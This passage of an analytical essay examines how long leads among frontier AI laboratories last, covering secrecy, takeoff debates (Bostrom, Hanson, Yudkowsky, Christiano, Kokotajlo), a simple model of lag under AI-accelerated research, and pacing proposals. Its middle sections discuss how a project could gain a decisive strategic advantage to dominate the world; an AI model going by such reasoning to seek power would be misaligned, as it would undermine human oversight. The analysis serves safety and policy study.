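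Comparing followers with and without a published method gives a better idea of the effect. DeepSeek took 130 days to follow o1-preview without OpenAI's method, while *DAPO* followed R1 in under two months with R1's paper to work from. *DAPO*'s task was much smaller, so the difference probably exaggerates how much the paper helped. Withholding the code of GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3 also seems to have caused only short delays. Hiding a method thus seems to delay a capable rival by a few weeks to a few months.

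Even if technical details leak within about a year, as Mansfield found they generally did, a leader that keeps improving can stay ahead for longer, as Rybka's developer did.

These lags exclude the models that companies were holding back in late 2026. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September. The public lag is two months, but the leader was seven months ahead. If the leader never releases its model, public rankings may show the follower in front.

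### Hiding that a result exists

A laboratory that hides its method still helps its rivals if it announces the result, as OpenAI did with o1. In the Navier–Stokes case, a rumour alone prompted a rival to start work.

Concealing the result itself can protect a lead for much longer. By 1974, cryptographers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. They kept it secret after discussions with America's National Security Agency, and academic researchers did not publish the technique until around 1990. IBM did not have to sell the technique or persuade anyone that it worked.

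AI companies struggle to stay this silent because they need to attract customers, investors and new staff. Information can also leak before a launch. News reports about Q* appeared in November 2023, ten months before o1-preview was released, although they gave few technical details.

A company could avoid some of this exposure by using a model only for its own research. Shlegeris expects more secrecy if one company's AI speeds up its research so much that the company feels safely ahead. It would then have less need to release the model.

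### What secrecy costs the laboratory

A secretive laboratory gets less help finding its mistakes. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. In private, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

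To judge a model's risks, evaluators sometimes need information that the company considers secret, which has led to arguments and redactions. Models withheld from the public still need evaluation. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Secrecy also makes it harder to hire and keep researchers, who build their reputations by publishing. ITdaily reports that some employees left DeepMind over its limits on publishing. Delaney and Acharya expect that very strict security would put off talented people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

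A secretive laboratory can still learn of most outside ideas until its rivals stop publishing too. Strict security can also prevent researchers within one company from combining their ideas, which AI research often requires.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan to end this secrecy from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would let each other see all their AI research. Any researcher could look at another's training code and model designs, and the two countries could agree to ban work that either considered dangerous. Laboratories could then no longer keep a lead by hiding their methods, but those with more chips would still have an advantage.

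## Can a short lead still become a lasting advantage?

The best closed language models are about four months ahead of open ones on Epoch AI's index. A lead of that length could become much more valuable if AI takes over AI research, because the leader's AI could make years of ordinary progress before any rival has AI as good. Whether the leader could turn that progress into lasting control depends largely on how fast rivals can copy the leader's advances.

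### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the vocabulary for this question in *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom calls it fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the whole world, whether or not it chooses to.

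Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual lag between rivals. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, but lags in modern technological races have been far shorter. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. The United States followed the Soviet Union by four months in launching a satellite and by less than a month in sending a person into space. If lags of a few months to a few years are typical, the leader would probably finish a takeoff lasting days before anyone else had started. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. Either outcome is possible for a takeoff of intermediate length.

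In one of Bostrom's examples, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and another three to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the first of these points. Bostrom thinks a lead like this could be decisive, even though the two takeoffs overlap.

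The atomic bomb is also a reason for caution, because the United States had it alone for four years and did not take over the world. Readers in Katja Grace's online reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 7* (2014) disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a few early bombs followed by rapid production would have been enough. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived enormous losses in 1941 and 1942.

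### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had begun arguing about the same question in 2008, in essays that Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected in a book. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to become vastly more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours, according to a statement quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. ("Foom" is their word for such a jump.)

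Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking a short lead could last was that an AI that improves its own thinking finds the next improvement sooner, so one project's insights could compound before others had time to copy them. Inventing a better engine, by contrast, doesn't make someone a better inventor. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could easily exchange what they had learned. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes his later attempt to work out how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether the resulting growth would stay within one project.

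Hanson expected AI to progress more like the rest of the economy. In a later summary of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". Growth comes from many of them, which firms sell to one another or copy. A project that kept to itself would have to do without everyone else's improvements, so he expected projects that shared and traded to do better. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* calls this outcome a rising tide and warns that humans could still fare badly in it.

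Evidence from language models gives both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. DeepSeek distilled much of R1's reasoning ability into Qwen and Llama models, so skills can transfer between models of different designs more easily than Yudkowsky expected. But the leading American laboratories increasingly hide their methods, while Hanson expected sharing to prevail. People have also done most of the research so far, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once they no longer do.

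### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, as expecting a world that changes "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". In his view, before anyone has an AI that can do research alone, many developers will have AIs that do parts of it less well, with people filling the gaps. Companies will already be competing to use these systems. No project would then jump from an ordinary position to dominance, because its rivals would have AI that was only slightly worse.

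Christiano also doubts that a company could overpower the rest of the world by becoming more productive. The reading group considered a team with a $1 billion budget whose productivity rose 10,000-fold. Its output would match that of $10 trillion of ordinary spending, or about an eighth of the world's output in 2014. A 1,000-fold rise would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize such a company's assets than the reverse. But AI companies are now much larger, and one with a $50 billion budget would need only a 200-fold rise to reach the same $10 trillion.

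Christiano allowed for an exception in which AI research suddenly became the most important resource in the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then have 90% of what mattered. He considered this unlikely because the change would have to be both rapid and unexpected. Governments and investors now watch AI companies closely, so complete surprise is less likely than it was in 2014.

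### Kokotajlo's reply, and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, accepted Christiano's picture but argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could still win. He put the chance at 30% or more. In his view, at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would equal 30 years of progress at the old rate. The low end, under four months, is slightly shorter than the lag measured for open models.

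In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public innovations, but only the inventor can use a private one. The project with the most private innovations is therefore ahead, even if everyone else combined invents more. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because the same kinds of people and institutions would still be keeping the secrets. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

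Kokotajlo compares a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but that range is too high. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would therefore meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then starts innovating ten times as fast, the follower gains 100 a year and needs less than four months to get those 30. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas that the follower lacks.

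If every project keeps all its ideas private, the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the follower gets most of the same acceleration and the lead in time shrinks sharply.

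Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share for a decisive lead. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might gain control of its own government instead of fighting it, for example by using AI for lobbying.

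A reader suggested that the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If so, a leader whose lead in ideas grew could become dangerous to its rivals even while its lead in months stayed the same.

### Four months at ten times the speed

A simple model shows how the two kinds of lead can separate. Call the progress that a laboratory makes in a month without help from AI an ordinary month. Suppose the follower is four months behind when the leader builds an AI that makes research ten times as fast. The follower needs four more months to build an equally good AI. In that time the leader makes

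4 × 10 = 40 ordinary months

of progress, or more than three years' worth. The gap in progress has grown from 4 ordinary months to 40.

From then on, the follower also works ten times as fast. If it does all its own research, the gap stays at 40 months of work at the ordinary pace. The follower can cover that in four calendar months, so it is still four months behind.

The follower can close the gap only by moving faster than the leader. AI might help with this, because it can read papers, test competing explanations of a rival's results and write the code. The follower also doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. If copying lets it progress at f times the ordinary pace while the leader continues at 10 times, it catches up after

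40 / (f − 10) months

This takes 20 months at 12 times the ordinary pace, 8 months at 15 times, and 4 months at 20 times. Copying alone is unlikely to take the follower past the leader, because less remains to copy as the gap closes.

The follower does much better if it can use the leader's AI before it has built its own. The table shows the case where this access gives the follower the full tenfold speed-up, so it does its own research at the leader's pace.

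| When the follower's research speeds up | Gap in ordinary months | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 4 | 12 days |
| One month later | 13 | 1.3 months |
| Two months later | 22 | 2.2 months |
| Four months later, with its own AI | 40 | 4 months |

These numbers exaggerate the jump, because real AI improves in many steps and both laboratories already use it.

### Returns, experiments and access

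Whether a short lead becomes a large advantage depends on how much harder research gets as AI improves. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes four months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the last, because the better AI more than makes up for the harder problems. The leader finishes five generations in 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 months, when a follower that started four months later hasn't yet finished one. If each generation instead takes one and a half times as long as the last, the leader finishes its first three in months 4, 10 and 19, and the follower finishes them in months 8, 14 and 23. The follower is never more than one generation behind. It is four months behind in both cases, but the leader gains something like the advantage Yudkowsky described only in the first.

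Experiments could slow the leader down. An AI may write code in seconds and then wait days for a training run. If half of research time is waiting of this kind, making the other half ten times as fast gives a total speed-up of only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

In four months, the leader would then make about 7 months of progress at the ordinary pace, instead of 40. If waiting takes up a tenth of research time, the leader would make about 21 months of progress.

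A company with ten times as many chips as a rival can run more AI systems that do research, as well as more experiments. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap in capability could widen even if the ratio of computing power stays the same. In April 2026 it judged the effect to be perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

Governments partly decide who can use the leader's best model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video published with Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). A leader can also withhold access by never releasing the model.

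A proposal that Willison quoted in September 2026 would reverse the leader's advantage. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. In the simple model, the followers would work ten times as fast as the leader and close a four-month gap in about two weeks. The first to overtake the leader would have to stop using its own best model for this research. The leader would have little reason to agree unless someone could force it to.

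### Are games and solvers a fair comparison?

The record of games and solvers may be a poor guide to AI that improves itself. A strong chess engine such as Stockfish can score positions for training its successor, but people still have to think of most improvements and program them. A strong language model can help with both. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Most of the measured lags come from before that summer, when having the best program helped a developer much less in making a better one.

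Games and solvers are still among the few fields where researchers can date each advance and compare programs over many years. Nobody has yet measured how fast rivals copy a laboratory whose AI does most of the research. The case for a decisive lead relies on comparisons with steamships and atomic bombs, which resemble self-improving AI even less than chess programs do. The history of games and solvers can help estimate the initial copying delay, which the model sets at four months. It cannot show whether AI will make research two or ten times faster, or whether the leader will get that speedup long before its rivals.

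### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. It put the current American lead at several months or more. To extend the lead, Anthropic wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and act against distillation. In its favourable scenario, China would wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028.

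Anthropic calls the competition an ongoing contest without a finish line, but it expects a lead to reinforce itself. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and better models help with the research. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

That ratio alone probably wouldn't produce the lead that Anthropic describes. If leaders' effective compute grows 41-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, and followers copy every method at once, an 11-fold gap in training compute gives leaders a lead of about eight months. The lead grows to 14 months if software improves efficiency only twofold a year. A two-year lead would require a much larger gap in compute, much slower copying, or AI research that speeds up the leader far more than its rivals.

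By July, Anthropic itself was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The warning supports its case for stricter controls, but it also shows that the lead was far from secure. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its competitors, so its estimates need independent support.

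Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenged the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and in the new paper Anthropic expects something similar by 2028. Ding doubts that the outcome will depend on such a short period. He also disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could put new AI abilities to military use within weeks. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects were in communication, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

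In Ding's view, a one-year lead in the best model matters less than how well a country uses the models it has. Ding acknowledges that self-improving AI might spread faster than earlier technologies, but expects organisations to need time to adapt. One reader objected that this reply does not take rapid self-improvement seriously enough. Anthropic's argument is weakest if Ding is right that adaptation will take time, because China could catch up before the lead had much effect.

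Chinese state media rejected Anthropic's proposals. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the company for advising Washington to slow China down instead of calling for cooperation. In September, Amodei predicted that restrictions could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to propose such restrictions while asking China to cooperate on slowing AI.

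### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei nevertheless wants the leaders to slow down too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible American legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

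The proposal's effect on a lead depends on which laboratories have to wait. The table applies the proposal to the model with a four-month lag, assuming a laboratory works at the ordinary pace while it waits.

| Who waits | Gap in ordinary months once both use their AI | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 4 months |
| The leader, for 14 days | 36 | 3.6 months |
| The leader, for 60 days | 22 | 2.2 months |
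| The leader, for 90 days | 13 | 1.3 months |
| Both, for 90 days | 40 | 4 months |

A rule that makes everyone wait delays progress without changing the lead. If the rule covered only American companies, it would use up much of their lead over China. The loss would be smaller in practice than the table indicates, because the companies could keep using their older models during the wait.

Anthropic has promised to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous capabilities are six generations away once self-improvement takes off,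 so the waits would total only 84 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is more positive about the method, but wants longer waits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate their effects. If waits of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are median estimates, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

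### How much time a lead buys for safety

A leader that wants to stay in front can spend no more extra time on safety than the length of its lead. With a four-month lead, it could stop advancing for four months before its follower caught up, or work at half speed for eight months, which is also a four-month delay. The 40-month gap in progress doesn't give it more time, because the follower can make 40 months of progress at the ordinary pace in four calendar months once its own AI is equally fast. If copying speeds up further, the leader has even less time.

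Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. A four-month lead is much shorter than that, but the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper would be about enough. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

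Lifland thinks the risk cannot become very small without a slowdown of many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. Kokotajlo has moved in the same direction, and in a 2026 Lawfare podcast he discussed his group's plan for open research between the two countries.

A single company's lead is usually even shorter than its country's, because its nearest rival may be another American company. That autumn, Anthropic's side had mathematical results as hard as OpenAI's within 73 days. If one company stops alone, the other can pass it long before China does. A law that slows all American companies equally would let them use the country's whole lead over China without changing which company is ahead. Amodei similarly argues that coordinated slowing would preserve companies' commercial positions.

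A longer lead doesn't guarantee that the leader will use it to improve safety. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race feel more pressure to skip precautions, but a company far ahead might just try to extend its lead. Ding cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams keep their progress private, adding teams increases the danger at low levels of capability and reduces it at higher ones.

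Ding also warns that stricter chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate on safety, including on using chips to check whether countries keep an agreement. So the controls might give American companies a few more months but make it harder to negotiate the years Lifland thinks they need.
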